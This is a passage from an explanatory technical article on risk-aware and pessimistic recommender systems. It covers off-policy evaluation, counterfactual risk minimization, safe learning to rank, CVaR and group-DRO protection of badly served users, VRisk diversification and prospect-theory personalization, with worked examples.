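The second form multiplies and divides by π₀. It is an average over the logging policy's own recommendations, with each reward weighted by π/π₀. A log of n recommendations with rewards rᵢ therefore gives the estimate

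V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ rᵢ·π(aᵢ|cᵢ)/π₀(aᵢ|cᵢ)

The probability π₀ is called the *propensity*, and the method is called *inverse propensity weighting*. Suppose the 1,010 views above came from a logging policy that showed X with probability 1/101 and Y otherwise. To evaluate a policy that always shows X, we count each of X's two clicks 101 times, so the estimate is 202/1,010 = 20%. For a policy that always shows Y, we count each of Y's clicks 1.01 times, and the estimate is 15%.

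These estimates are right on average, but the one for X depends on two clicks with very large weights. The method also needs π₀ to be above zero for every item the new policy might show. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, point out that if the logging policy never tries some options, even unlimited data may not be enough to find the best policy. A recommender that always shows its top-N list never tries the other items, so a platform that wants to learn from its logs has to include some randomness in its recommendations.

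### Counterfactual risk minimization

Swaminathan and Joachims' remedy was to penalize policies whose estimated value is unreliable. "Risk" in the name of their method means expected loss, as it does in empirical risk minimization. With rewards between 0 and 1, their objective is

maximize over π: ū − λ·√(Var(u)/n), where uᵢ = rᵢ·min(M, π(aᵢ|cᵢ)/π₀(aᵢ|cᵢ))

Here ū is the mean of the weighted rewards, Var(u) is their sample variance and λ sets the degree of caution. The cap M limits the weight of any single observation. The penalty is λ standard errors, so the formula gives a lower limit for a whole policy.

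Without a cap, the standard error is 14.1 percentage points for always showing X and 1.1 for always showing Y. Always showing Y scores better once λ exceeds 0.38. At λ = 1.64, X scores −3% and Y scores 13%, much as in the table. But the recommender can also mix the two. The best mixture at λ = 1.64 shows X about 2.5% of the time, up from 1% in the logs, so in this case even a pessimistic recommender would show the promising item slightly more often.

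The cap is also a form of pessimism. With M = 10, X's two clicks count ten times each instead of 101 times, and its estimate falls from 20% to 2%. The cap is pessimistic only if rewards are never negative. If a click scored 0 and a missed click scored −1, a policy that avoided everything in the logs would get an estimated score of 0, the best possible. Swaminathan and Joachims therefore rescale the rewards before training.

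They derived the objective from a bound that holds for all the policies under consideration at once. With probability at least 1 − γ, a policy's true expected loss is no more than its estimated loss plus

√(18·Var(u)·Q/n) + 15·M·Q/(n − 1)

where Q grows with the number and variety of policies and with the required confidence. *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2018) notes that when the variance is small enough, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, which is faster than the usual 1/√n. In practice, Swaminathan and Joachims chose λ by testing different values on a quarter of the logged data, and they set M to the 90th percentile of the propensities in the training data divided by the 10th. A policy trained this way does not inherit the confidence level in the bound.

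Their tests simulated feedback on a different task, assigning several labels to texts, images or genes. They trained a logging policy on 5% of the data, recorded only how many of its labels were wrong, and averaged ten runs. With the same optimization method, adding the variance penalty reduced the error by 22% on one dataset and by 0.3% to 3% on the other three. Every version beat the logging policy. When they made the logging policy almost deterministic, the method could only match that policy's most likely choices.

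Researchers have since looked for smoother ways to limit large weights. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) uses exponential smoothing, which raises the propensity to a power below 1. With a power of 0.5, X's weight falls from 101 to about 10. The paper also uses *PAC-Bayesian* theory to derive a bound that covers a whole family of policies and penalizes distance from the logging policy. The resulting objective accounts for both the bias that smoothing introduces and the variance it removes.

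### Pessimistic reward models

A platform can also train a model to predict the reward of each item and then distrust the predictions that rest on little data. *Pessimistic Reward Models for Off-Policy Learning in Recommendation* (2021) introduced this approach for recommenders, and Jeunen and Goethals' 2022 paper extends it. They use *ridge regression*, a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients. Its Bayesian form has simple formulas for the predicted reward of an item with features x and for the variance of that prediction:

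mean = xᵀθ̂, variance = σ²·xᵀ(AᵀA + ℓI)⁻¹x

Here θ̂ is the vector of fitted coefficients, A holds the features of the logged recommendations, σ² is the noise in the rewards and ℓ is the strength of the penalty. The system subtracts a chosen number of standard deviations from each item's mean and recommends the item with the highest result.

If each item has only its own yes-or-no feature, the mean is clicks/(views + ℓ) and the standard deviation is σ/√(views + ℓ). With ℓ = 1 and σ = 0.4, X has a mean of 18% and a standard deviation of 12 points, and Y has a mean of 15% and a standard deviation of 1 point. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves 6% for X and 14% for Y. With richer features, clicks on similar items can reduce the uncertainty about X.

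A stronger penalty alone could have solved this example. With ℓ = 10, X's mean is only 10%, so ordinary ridge regression already prefers Y. A fair test therefore has to compare pessimism with a well-regularized average. The 2023 survey *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* describes how Jeunen and Goethals compared lower limits with ordinary estimates and with Bayesian point estimates. They tuned the width of the margin.

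Jeunen and Goethals found that pessimism significantly and robustly improved recommendation performance across a wide range of simulated environments. It helped most when the logging policy had randomized little, when there were few training examples and when there were many items to choose from. These conditions are normal on real platforms, but the users in the study were simulated. The variance formula also assumes the linear model is correct. If the model is wrong, more data will reduce the estimated uncertainty without removing the error.

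### Safe ranking through exposure

Ranked lists make the weighting problem much worse. There are 1.86 million ways to fill five positions from 20 documents, so the logging policy may have shown a particular ranking once or never. *Safe Deployment for Counterfactual Learning to Rank with Exposure-Based Risk Minimization* (Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2023) compares policies by the attention each document gets instead of by whole rankings.

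They assume that a user clicks on a document if the user examines it and finds it relevant, and that examination depends only on its position. A document's *exposure* ρ(d) is the probability that the user examines it. In their simulations this was 1 for the first position, 1/4 for the second and 1/25 for the fifth. The estimated number of clicks per list is

Û(π) = (1/N) Σ (ρ(d)/ρ₀(d))·cᵢ(d), summed over all documents d in the logged lists i = 1 to N

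where cᵢ(d) is 1 for a click and ρ₀ is exposure under the logging policy. If the old ranking always put a document fifth and the new one puts it first, each click on it counts 25 times.

The method then measures how far the new ranking moves exposure. Dividing each exposure by Z, the total for the list, gives shares ρ′ that add up to 1. The *divergence* is

d₂ = E[Σ ρ′(d)²/ρ₀′(d)], averaged over search queries

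It is 1 if the exposure does not change. Swapping the fourth and fifth documents on every query raises it to only 1.01, but swapping the first two raises it to 2.9, and swapping the first and fifth raises it to 17. Gupta and colleagues prove that the variance of Û is at most Z·d₂/N, and they train the new policy to maximize the lower limit

Û(π) − √((Z/N)·((1 − δ)/δ)·d₂)

With δ = 0.05 and 400 logged lists, the penalty is 0.26 clicks for the old ranking and 1.10 for a ranking that swaps the first and fifth items. The swap could add at most 0.1 clicks in the simulations, so the method would normally keep the old order. With 40 million lists, the difference between the two penalties falls to 0.003 clicks.

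To test the method, they trained logging policies on 3% of the relevance judgments in three search datasets and simulated clicks on lists of five documents. The clicks were noisy. A user who examined a document clicked with 20% probability if it was irrelevant and 30% if it was rated perfect. The table gives nDCG for the top five results, averaged over ten runs.

| Dataset | Logged lists | Logging policy | Exposure weighting alone | With the risk penalty |
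|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Webscope | 400 | 0.677 | 0.659 | 0.677 |
| Yahoo Webscope | 40 million | 0.677 | 0.723 | 0.723 |
| MSLR-WEB30k | 400 | 0.435 | 0.389 | 0.434 |
| MSLR-WEB30k | 40 million | 0.435 | 0.474 | 0.473 |
| Istella | 400 | 0.635 | 0.576 | 0.635 |
| Istella | 40 million | 0.635 | 0.696 | 0.695 |

In these simulations, the penalty avoided a drop of 3% to 11% with 400 lists. With 40 million, it lowered nDCG by at most 0.001, and Gupta and colleagues saw no noticeable delay between those two sizes. A penalty based on whole rankings was harmful, however. On Istella with 400 lists, it lowered nDCG from 0.578 to 0.449, probably because the researchers had to estimate the probabilities of rankings from very few observations.

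Gupta and colleagues also report that their method needed 89% to 97% fewer interactions than exposure weighting alone to match the logging policy. On MSLR-WEB30k, it needed about 350 instead of 10,000. But this reduction mostly measures how fast the method learns to imitate the old ranker, which it had to reconstruct from the logs. A platform that still has its old ranker can match it without any data.

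*Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) overstates the method's guarantee when it says the new policy is at least as good as the old one. The formula only requires the new ranking's lower limit to reach the old ranking's lower limit. At 400 lists and δ = 0.05, that limit is 0.26 clicks below the old ranking's estimated value, in a simulation where no list could average more than 0.44 clicks. The proof also covers only a policy fixed in advance, but the method searches for the best policy in the same data. That search brings back the Optimiser's Curse, which Swaminathan and Joachims' bound accounts for through Q. The method's good results with little data are therefore stronger evidence than the guarantee.

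### Safety without a model of user behaviour

The 2023 method also fails if its click model is wrong. People often click on the first result because they trust the search engine. *Practical and Robust Safety Guarantees for Advanced Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2024) first extends the method to this *trust bias*. It uses a *doubly robust* estimator, which starts from predicted relevance and uses weighted clicks to correct the prediction errors. In the paper's simulation, a document with a predicted relevance of 0.5 should get a click 83% of the time in first place and 34% of the time in fifth. A click in first place is therefore weak evidence that the prediction was too low.

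With fewer than 100,000 simulated queries, the doubly robust estimator alone did much worse than the logging policy. The safe version matched the logging policy after about 500 queries and eventually did as well as the doubly robust estimator alone. But in the main test of the safe version, δ was 0.95, so the formal bound had to hold only 5% of the time.

Their second method, *proximal ranking policy optimization* (PRPO), needs no click model for its safety limit. Let ω(d) be the weight of a document's position in the quality score, ω₀(d) its weight in the old ranking and r(d) its estimated relevance, which can be negative after the corrections. PRPO maximizes the sum over all documents of

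min(ω/ω₀, ε₊)·r if r is positive, or max(ω/ω₀, ε₋)·r if r is negative

With the position weights of nDCG and ε₊ = 1.15, moving a good document from eighth place to sixth increases its weight by 13%, and moving it to fifth increases it by 23%. The objective counts at most a 15% increase, so moving the document above fifth place doesn't increase the objective any further, even if the relevance estimate is wildly wrong.

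Gupta and colleagues call this safety unconditional. They prove that, for any permitted drop in quality, some values of ε₋ and ε₊ keep the loss within that limit. But the proof sets both to 1, where the ranking cannot change, so it doesn't show how much quality a platform could lose at ε₊ = 1.15 or 2. The evidence for looser limits comes from tests with simulated users who mostly clicked on the wrong documents. The safe doubly robust method's performance collapsed as such clicks accumulated, because its penalty shrinks with more data. PRPO's largest drops were about 12% on Yahoo Webscope, 10% on MSLR-WEB30k and 20% on Istella.

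Those losses are large for a safe method, given that a ranker trained on the true relevance labels beat the logging policy by only 7%, 10% and 12% on the same three datasets in the 2023 experiments. The hostile tests also used fixed limits, while the main test loosened them as data accumulated, with ε₋ = 100/N and ε₊ = N/100. After a million queries, that range runs from 0.0001 to 10,000, which is almost no limit. A platform therefore has to choose between fixed limits that keep protecting it and looser ones that let it benefit fully from its data.

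### New items and the return to exploration

All these methods favour items the logging policy already showed, which is a particular problem for new items. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (2025) proposes Safe OPG for this case. It maximizes a policy's estimated value while keeping a lower bound on its true value above a threshold C. During training, the algorithm adjusts a penalty weight that determines how conservative the policy is.

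New items have no clicks in the logs, so they add nothing to a weighted estimate, much as untested items count for nothing under the conservative constraint. The lower limit must therefore stay above C on the familiar items alone. If Y has a lower limit of 13.1% and C is 12%, a policy could give about 8% of its recommendations to new items and still meet the condition even if nobody clicked on them.

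Once the new policy is live, it collects its own data and can correct mistakes, so there is less reason for pessimism. Sentenac and colleagues study this transition for a bandit that starts with logged data. If the logs cover every item but one, an optimistic algorithm spends its first rounds on the missing item even when good alternatives are available, while a pessimistic one may never try it. Their algorithm starts close to pessimism and becomes more optimistic as the number of rounds grows. They prove that it does nearly as well as the better of the two at any point, so a platform does not need to know in advance how long the policy will run. The proof covers a fixed set of items without user contexts, which is much simpler than a real recommender.

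## How can the worst-served users be protected?

The conservative constraint and the pessimistic methods mostly protect average reward, so a recommender that uses them can still serve a fifth of its users badly. Other methods try to raise the lowest results directly, either across users or across the different things one person might want from a list. This is a different goal from making results equal.

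### Giving badly served users more weight

Togashi and colleagues built their method, SAFER2, on *implicit alternating least squares* (iALS), a fast and widely used form of matrix factorization. It learns from records of what people liked, without any record of what they disliked. SAFER2 defines the loss of user u as

ℓᵤ = ½ × the average of (1 − score)² over the items u liked + (β₀/2) × the sum of score² over all items

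The first part is small when the liked items score close to 1. The second part, whose weight β₀ the designer chooses, pulls all other scores towards 0. Because the first part is an average, a user with ten liked films counts as much as one with 500. The iALS loss instead adds up the errors, so heavy users have more influence.

SAFER2 uses Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula to minimize the CVaR of these losses, whereas ordinary training would minimize their mean. Togashi and colleagues set the tail share s to 30% and add the usual penalty on large user and item vectors.

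The difficulty is the term max(0, ℓᵤ − c) in that formula, which counts only the part of a user's loss above the threshold c and has a sharp corner there. A user just below the threshold has no influence on training, and one just above it has full influence. SAFER2 replaces the corner with a smooth curve, which gives each user a weight between 0 and 1:

zᵤ = Φ((ℓᵤ − c)/h)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and h sets how gradually the weight rises with loss. With c = 0.4 and h = 0.1, a user's weight is 0.02 at a loss of 0.2, 0.16 at 0.3, 0.5 at the threshold of 0.4 and 0.84 at 0.5. No weight exceeds 1, so even a user with a very large loss counts only slightly more than others in the tail.

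Training then repeats a short cycle:

1. Calculate every user's loss from the current user and item vectors, which start out random.
2. Find the threshold c at which the users' weights average s. On large datasets, a random tenth of the users is enough for this step.
3. Calculate each user's weight.
4. Hold the item vectors fixed and find the best vector for each user.
5. Hold the user vectors fixed and find the best vector for each item, multiplying each user's errors by that user's weight.

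Once the weights are fixed, steps 4 and 5 are ordinary least squares problems. A computer can solve them in parallel, first for all users and then for all items. One pass through the data took 7% to 9% longer than with iALS.

Most of the protection probably comes from step 5. Togashi and colleagues tested the models on people who were not in the training data. For each person, the system calculated a user vector from 80% of their likes, with no extra weight for anyone, and used it to predict the other 20%. Only the item vectors carried over from training, so any benefit to badly served users had to come through those. A platform therefore doesn't need to know in advance which new users it will serve badly.

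### What SAFER2 gained

The table gives the recall of SAFER2 and three alternatives. "Average loss" is SAFER2's model and loss without CVaR, so comparing it with SAFER2 shows the effect of CVaR more clearly than comparing iALS with SAFER2.

| Dataset and measure | Users | iALS | Average loss | CVaR without smoothing | SAFER2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M, recall at 20 | All | 0.3450 | 0.3448 | 0.3318 | 0.3517 |
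| | Worst 30% | 0.1166 | 0.1189 | 0.1061 | 0.1279 |
| MovieLens 20M, recall at 50 | All | 0.5263 | 0.5275 | 0.5031 | 0.5308 |
| | Worst 30% | 0.2085 | 0.2088 | 0.1975 | 0.2152 |
| Million Song Dataset, recall at 50 | All | 0.3590 | 0.3544 | 0.3234 | 0.3585 |
| | Worst 30% | 0.0963 | 0.0945 | 0.0781 | 0.0983 |

On MovieLens 1M, SAFER2 raised recall in the tail by 10% over iALS and by 8% over average loss. For a badly served user with 20 held-out films, the gain over iALS means 2.6 correct films in the top 20 instead of 2.3. On the Million Song Dataset, tail recall was 2% higher than with iALS, and average recall was about 0.1% lower. For badly served users with 12 held-out songs, which is about the average in that dataset, the tail gain means one more correct song for roughly every 40 users.

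SAFER2 also raised average recall on both MovieLens datasets, even though it gives most users less weight. This is possible because ordinary training minimizes average loss on the training data, which is only a proxy for recall among new users. Togashi and colleagues suggest that SAFER2 generalizes better when there are few test users. MovieLens 1M had only 1,000 test users, 300 of them in the tail, so chance could have affected the result, but SAFER2 was also generally ahead across 50 random splits of that dataset.

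The tail is the 30% of users each method served worst. The 300 people in SAFER2's tail may not be the same as those in iALS's, so the figures do not show that particular users got better recommendations. The choice of model can also matter as much as the choice of objective. On MovieLens 20M, a neural network with ordinary training had a recall at 100 of 0.3376 in the tail, slightly above SAFER2's 0.3342.

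CVaR without smoothing lowered recall everywhere, including in the tail it was meant to protect. On the Million Song Dataset, tail recall was 17% lower than with average loss. The training procedure caused this failure. The unsmoothed objective has a sharp corner, which makes a user's influence depend on all of that user's scores together, so the algorithm can no longer solve for each item separately. Togashi and colleagues had to use small gradient steps instead, which were slow and unstable. On the two larger datasets, this version had not converged after 50 passes through the data, while iALS and SAFER2 needed about ten.

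SAFER2 had similar trouble when h was very small, because users' weights jumped between 0 and 1 from one pass to the next. When h was extremely large, all users had the same weight, so the method became ordinary training and lost its advantage for the worst-served users. A platform has to find a value in between by trial and error. There is also no proof that the algorithm always converges.

### Protecting groups of users

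A platform may care more about a recognizable group, such as people with unusual tastes, than about whoever has the highest loss. Wen, Yi and colleagues (2022) show in *Distributionally-robust Recommendations for Improving Worst-case User Experience* how such a group can lose out over time. They divided MovieLens 1M users by how many of the films each user watched were popular. Niche users (20%) watched mostly obscure films, "blockbuster" users (54%) watched mostly popular ones, and the rest had mixed tastes.

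Wen and colleagues trained a recommender on average loss, simulated how users would respond to its top 100 films, retrained it on those responses and repeated the process for ten rounds. The relevance of niche users' recommendations fell from 0.3 to 0.09. Average relevance across all users stayed level, so a platform that monitored only the average would have missed the decline. A shortage of data doesn't explain the decline, since each group of users supplied about a third of the ratings. However, the simulation exaggerates the problem because its niche users disliked popular films, while real ones probably enjoy some of them.

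*Group DRO* trains the model to do well on the worst-served group. It gives each group g a weight w_g, and after each training step it updates the weights by

w_g ← w_g × exp(η × loss of group g), then rescales them to add up to 1

Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 0.9. With η = 0.1, the second group has two-thirds of the total weight after ten steps if the losses do not change. As its loss falls, its weight grows more slowly. Wen and colleagues found 0.1 too high in their experiments because the worst group took so much of the weight that the model did not learn enough about the others.

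A training batch may also contain very few members of a small group, which makes the group's measured loss and its weight fluctuate from batch to batch. Wen and colleagues' *Streaming-DRO* replaces each group's latest loss with a running average, in which the latest batch counts for about 10%. The table compares these methods with standard training and with *inverse weighting*, which gives small groups more weight. It reports recall at 100, averaged over five runs.

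| Dataset | Training | All users | Worst group | Blockbuster users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 20M | Standard | 0.356 | 0.193 | 0.457 |
| | Inverse weighting | 0.357 | 0.192 | 0.460 |
| | Group DRO | 0.358 | 0.218 | 0.443 |
| | Streaming-DRO | 0.365 | 0.222 | 0.451 |
| Amazon Books | Standard | 0.130 | 0.123 | 0.129 |
| | Inverse weighting | 0.130 | 0.118 | 0.119 |
| | Group DRO | 0.142 | 0.132 | 0.132 |
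| | Streaming-DRO | 0.146 | 0.139 | 0.139 |

On MovieLens, Streaming-DRO improved results for the worst-served group and on average, while results for blockbuster users fell by about 1%. On Amazon, all three groups gained. Inverse weighting gives small groups more weight on the assumption that they are badly served. It failed on Amazon, where niche readers supplied only 11% of the ratings but already had the best recommendations. The extra weight raised their recall from 0.153 to 0.194 and lowered it for the majority.

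Group DRO can protect only the groups it has been given. In *Improving Minimax Group Fairness in Sequential Recommendation*, Acharya, Wardrope and colleagues (2025) examined how much this matters by training a model to predict the next item in a user's history, using product views from the shopping dataset Retailrocket. They grouped users in two ways, by the popularity of the items they viewed and by the length of their history. Group DRO requires each user to be in a single group, so it could use only one grouping at a time. CVaR needs no groups, because it trains only on the users with the highest losses in each batch.

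| Training | nDCG at 20, niche users | Users with short histories | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.212 | 0.186 | 0.223 |
| Group DRO by popularity | 0.216 | 0.194 | 0.230 |
| Group DRO by history length | 0.224 | 0.201 | 0.236 |
| CVaR | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.241 |

Surprisingly, Group DRO helped niche users more when it grouped people by history length than when it singled out niche users. CVaR did better still for both groups, and only users with long histories did slightly better under Streaming-DRO grouped by history length. Results on MovieLens 1M were similar. Acharya and colleagues recommend CVaR because of these results and because platforms often don't know users' age or ethnicity and may face legal limits on using that information.

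In this dataset, 75% of users had short histories, so improving their results was bound to raise the average. The comparison is otherwise fair to standard training, because Acharya and colleagues chose the model's size and the number of training passes to suit it, although each DRO method had one extra setting to tune.

Weighting groups instead of individual users may still help when behaviour is noisy. A user's loss may be high because several people share an account or because of accidental clicks, and extra weight will not make such behaviour predictable. Wen and colleagues chose groups partly because methods that can concentrate on any subset of the data are vulnerable to outliers. Averaging over a group removes much of this noise. The results on Retailrocket suggest that noise was not a serious problem there, but Group DRO could work better on a dataset with more erratic users.

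### Competing claims on the same list

Sellers or artists also compete for the limited places in a list. In *Equity by Design?*, Seputis, Timans and Verma (2026) study a marketplace that tries to protect badly served groups of users while guaranteeing every seller a minimum number of appearances. A user's loss is the share of relevance their list lacks compared with the best list of the same length. They minimize the CVaR of the groups' average losses, giving each group equal weight regardless of size. This narrowed the gaps between groups and kept overall relevance competitive.

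The guarantee to sellers reduced relevance more. Earlier research had found that it could leave relevance intact if each user gets one recommendation. Seputis and colleagues confirmed this on three datasets, but with lists of ten, the strictest guarantee made users' recommendations 15% to 25% less relevant. Suppose a service recommends songs by 100 artists to 1,000 listeners. If each listener gets one song, an equal split gives every artist ten listeners, and even an obscure artist may have ten fans. If each listener gets ten songs, every artist must appear in 100 lists, and many of the people who get an obscure artist's songs won't like them.

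Some researchers also dispute that the worst-served users should come first. *Aligning Performance with Contribution* (2026) argues that people who contribute more to the system should get recommendations at least as good as those who contribute less. It estimates a user's contribution from the number of their interactions and how those interactions affect training. In an idealized model, rewarding contribution encourages users to contribute more, and total performance is higher than when everyone gets equal performance.

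The two principles conflict on some datasets but not on others. In Wen and colleagues' MovieLens 20M data, niche users were the worst served, but they supplied about 35% of the ratings while making up only 17% of users, so both principles would favour them. On Retailrocket, the worst-served users had short histories, so the principles conflict. The argument from incentives is also weaker for these users, because many of them may be new, and new users who leave because of poor recommendations never have a chance to contribute.

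### Minority interests within one list

A recommender system can serve a user well on average and still ignore some of their interests. Takehi and colleagues measure this with *VRisk*, which applies CVaR to the interests a user might have at a given moment. VRisk treats an item's relevance to each interest as known and the user's current interest as uncertain, whereas the portfolio methods treat each item's rating as uncertain.

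The loss for an interest is the average relevance of the best possible list for that interest minus the average relevance of the list shown. VRisk is the average loss over the least-served share s of interests, weighted by their probabilities. Takehi and colleagues normally set s to 10%.

In the "jaguar" example, the user wants the car with probability 0.51 and the animal with probability 0.49. Each page has a relevance of 1 for one meaning and 0 for the other, and the list has two places.

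| List | Average relevance | Loss if the user wants the car | Loss if the user wants the animal | VRisk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pages about cars | 0.51 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One page about each | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two pages about the animal | 0.49 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Switching from two car pages to a mixed list lowers average relevance by 2% and halves the worst-case loss. The mixed list has lower VRisk for any s below 98%, so even a slight concern for the worst cases justifies it.

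Many diversity measures score a list separately for each interest and then average the scores by probability. Takehi and colleagues prove that this offers no protection if the score is a simple sum or average over items:

Σ p_c × (1/k) Σ rel(d, c) = (1/k) Σ (Σ p_c × rel(d, c))

Here p_c is the probability of interest c, and rel(d, c) is the relevance of item d to that interest. The left side averages over the k items in the list and then over interests, and the right side reverses the order. The right side is ordinary average relevance, so the two-car list scores highest.

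As with the portfolio methods, the value of VRisk depends on how many good items a user needs. If one relevant page is enough, even a system that maximizes the average success rate would choose the mixed list, so VRisk matters most when people want several good items.

It also has to decide how rare an interest must be to be left off the list. If the animal has a probability p below s, the two-car list has a VRisk of p/s, while the mixed list has 0.5. The mixed list is therefore safer only if p is above s/2. At the usual setting of s = 10%, a two-item list would include the animal if more than 5% of users wanted it.

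### The greedy algorithm and its guarantee

Finding the list with the lowest VRisk is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it quickly for every large problem. The *VRisker* algorithm fills one place at a time:

1. For each remaining item, calculate what the VRisk would be if the item were added.
2. Add the item that gives the lowest VRisk.
3. If several items tie, add the one with the highest average relevance.

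For "jaguar", no single first page lowers VRisk, because one meaning would still have no page. The algorithm breaks the tie by choosing a page about cars. For second place, another car page would leave VRisk at 1, while a page about the animal would lower it to 0.5. The algorithm therefore chooses the animal page, and the list covers both meanings.

Takehi and colleagues state that VRisker always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the greatest possible reduction in VRisk, provided that relevance adds up across items. But their proof uses one inequality in the wrong direction, and the guarantee fails in some cases. Suppose there are three interests with probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, and the list has three places. VRisk at 10% stays at 1 while any interest has no relevant item. The first two picks can't cover all three interests, so every option ties, and VRisker chooses the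 most likely interest both times. The other two interests still have nothing, and the third pick can't help both, so it is another tie and goes the same way. The list ends up with three items for one interest and a VRisk of 1, which is none of the possible reduction, although one item for each interest would have lowered VRisk to 2/3.

Breaking ties in favour of the interest with the largest loss would solve this case. The failure may be uncommon in practice. Takehi and colleagues also computed the best lists exactly, and VRisker came close to them on average across three datasets.

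### Results in search and on MovieLens

The best published result is a 33% reduction in VRisk with a 2% reduction in average relevance. It comes from lists of 25 documents on NTCIR INTENT-2, a search dataset of 95 queries with about six meanings each. The dataset includes the probability of each meaning, and human judges rated the documents separately for each one. Average relevance fell more in shorter lists, probably because a long list already includes the best documents for the main meaning, so replacing the weaker ones lowers average relevance only slightly.

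Across this dataset, a second search dataset and MovieLens 32M, VRisker typically lowered VRisk by 20% to 30%. With s at 5%, it reduced average relevance by about 3% to 5%. With s at 80%, it reduced average relevance by almost nothing but lowered VRisk by only 2% to 3%. Existing diversity methods such as xQuAD were generally no safer than ranking by relevance alone. VRisker also had the lowest VRisk when Takehi and colleagues added random errors to the interest probabilities, like those a real system's estimates would contain.

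The MovieLens test involved 42,902 users with more than 200 ratings each. Takehi and colleagues treated film genres as interests and took each genre's probability from the user's history. VRisker produced significantly lower VRisk than a plain ranking and took about 8 milliseconds per user to choose ten films from 71,933. But they gave the algorithm users' actual ratings instead of training a recommender to predict them, and they counted unrated films as irrelevant. A real system has to predict ratings, and its predictions may be worst for the genres a person seldom watches, which VRisker is supposed to protect.

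The test also magnified losses in rare genres because it calculated relevance by dividing a film's rating by the total probability of the film's genres. For a user who watches comedies 40% of the time and westerns 5% of the time, a four-star comedy has a relevance of 4/0.4 = 10 when they want a comedy, while a four-star western has a relevance of 4/0.05 = 80 when they want a western. (Films with several genres get less extreme values.) A list without westerns can therefore have eight times the loss of one without comedies, and the worst 10% will mostly consist of rare genres.

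A platform can also set a target below the relevance of the best possible list. When Takehi and colleagues set it at 40% of that relevance, VRisk fell to zero on MovieLens and the second search dataset, meaning every interest reached the target. Average relevance stayed close to its maximum.

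## Should recommendations fit each user's own attitude to risk?

In most of the methods described so far, the designer chooses one degree of caution for all users. But two shoppers who read the same reviews may reasonably make different choices. Suppose every buyer of one headphone model gave it 4 stars, while 80% of the buyers of another gave it 5 stars and the rest gave it 1. The second has a higher average, 4.2, but also a one-in-five chance of being a very bad purchase. Some people would take that chance, and others would buy the first.

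Economists call people *risk averse* if they prefer a sure outcome to a gamble with the same average, *risk seeking* if they prefer the gamble and *risk neutral* if they are indifferent. Expected utility theory represents this attitude by the shape of a utility function. If a person's utility for x dollars is √x, an even chance of $100 or nothing has an expected utility of 5, the same as a sure $25. The person is risk averse because $25 is less than the gamble's average of $50. A function that gets steeper as x grows, such as x², describes a risk-seeking person.

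### Prospect theory

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed *prospect theory* in 1979 because people's choices often violated expected utility theory. In prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a *reference point*, such as what they expected. Losses affect them more than gains of the same size. People also give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little.

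Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, revised the theory and estimated its parameters from the choices of 25 graduate students. The value of a gain or loss x is

v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain, or −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for a loss

and a probability p gets the weight

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where γ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. An 80% chance of a gain therefore counts as 0.61, and a 20% chance of a loss as 0.26. The numbers are medians across the students. To accept a coin toss that could lose them $100, the students typically wanted a possible gain of $202.

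The same person can be risk averse in one situation and risk seeking in another. The 25 students in Tversky and Kahneman's study valued a 95% chance of winning $100 at only $78, but they valued a 5% chance of winning $100 at $14. The pattern reversed for losses. The students considered a 95% chance of losing $100 as bad as a sure loss of $84, and a 5% chance as bad as a sure loss of $8. Of the 25 students, 22 showed this whole pattern. Students who were unusually cautious about likely gains were not generally cautious about likely losses, and Tversky and Kahneman concluded that there is no general trait of risk aversion. If they are right, a recommender cannot describe a user's attitude to risk with a single number.

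### How RARE ranks items

Ge, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Personalized Risk Preferences for Recommendation*, built prospect theory into a recommender called RARE. It learns separate parameters for each user and item from purchase records, and works as follows:

1. Take the item's past ratings as the probabilities of each outcome, from 1 to 5 stars. If nobody has given one of the five ratings, fit a smooth curve (a Weibull distribution) to the ratings so that every outcome has some probability.
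2. Turn each possible rating into a gain or loss, x = price × tanh(rating − expectation). The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, so the most a buyer can gain or lose is the price. RARE learns one expectation for each user.
3. Calculate the value of each outcome, k·x^α for a gain or −(−x)^β for a loss. Here k, α and β are all between 0 and 1. A small k makes losses matter more than gains.
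4. Multiply each value by the weight w(p) of its probability and add up the results. The total is the item's *prospect value*.
5. Recommend the items with the highest prospect values.

Take the headphones, with a price of 1 and an expectation of 3.5 stars, and use Tversky and Kahneman's parameters, so that k is 1/2.25. (For simplicity, this leaves out the smooth curve.) For the steady pair, x is tanh(0.5) = 0.46, and the prospect value is 0.46^0.88/2.25, or about 0.23. For the divisive pair, 5 stars has a value of 0.407 and 1 star has a value of −0.988, so the prospect value is

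0.407 × 0.607 − 0.988 × 0.257 = −0.007

RARE therefore recommends the steady pair, despite its lower average rating. Either the extra weight on losses or the distorted probabilities would produce this result on its own, but a higher expectation would reverse it.

| Headphones | Average rating | Prospect value if the user expects 3.5 stars | Prospect value if the user expects 4.5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|
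| Steady: always 4 stars | 4.0 | 0.23 | −0.51 |
| Divisive: 80% 5 stars, 20% 1 star | 4.2 | −0.01 | −0.12 |

A user who expects 4.5 stars considers 4 stars a certain disappointment, and only the divisive pair offers a chance of avoiding one.

To learn the parameters, Ge and colleagues compare each purchase with two random items the user never bought. The model makes each item's probability of purchase proportional to e^V, where V is its prospect value. If the two pairs of headphones were the only options and the user expected 3.5 stars, the steady pair would have a 56% chance of being bought. Training adjusts the parameters to make the actual purchases as probable as possible. Each of α, β, k and the two values of γ is the sum of a general level, a user term, an item term and the product of a user vector and an item vector, as in matrix factorization.

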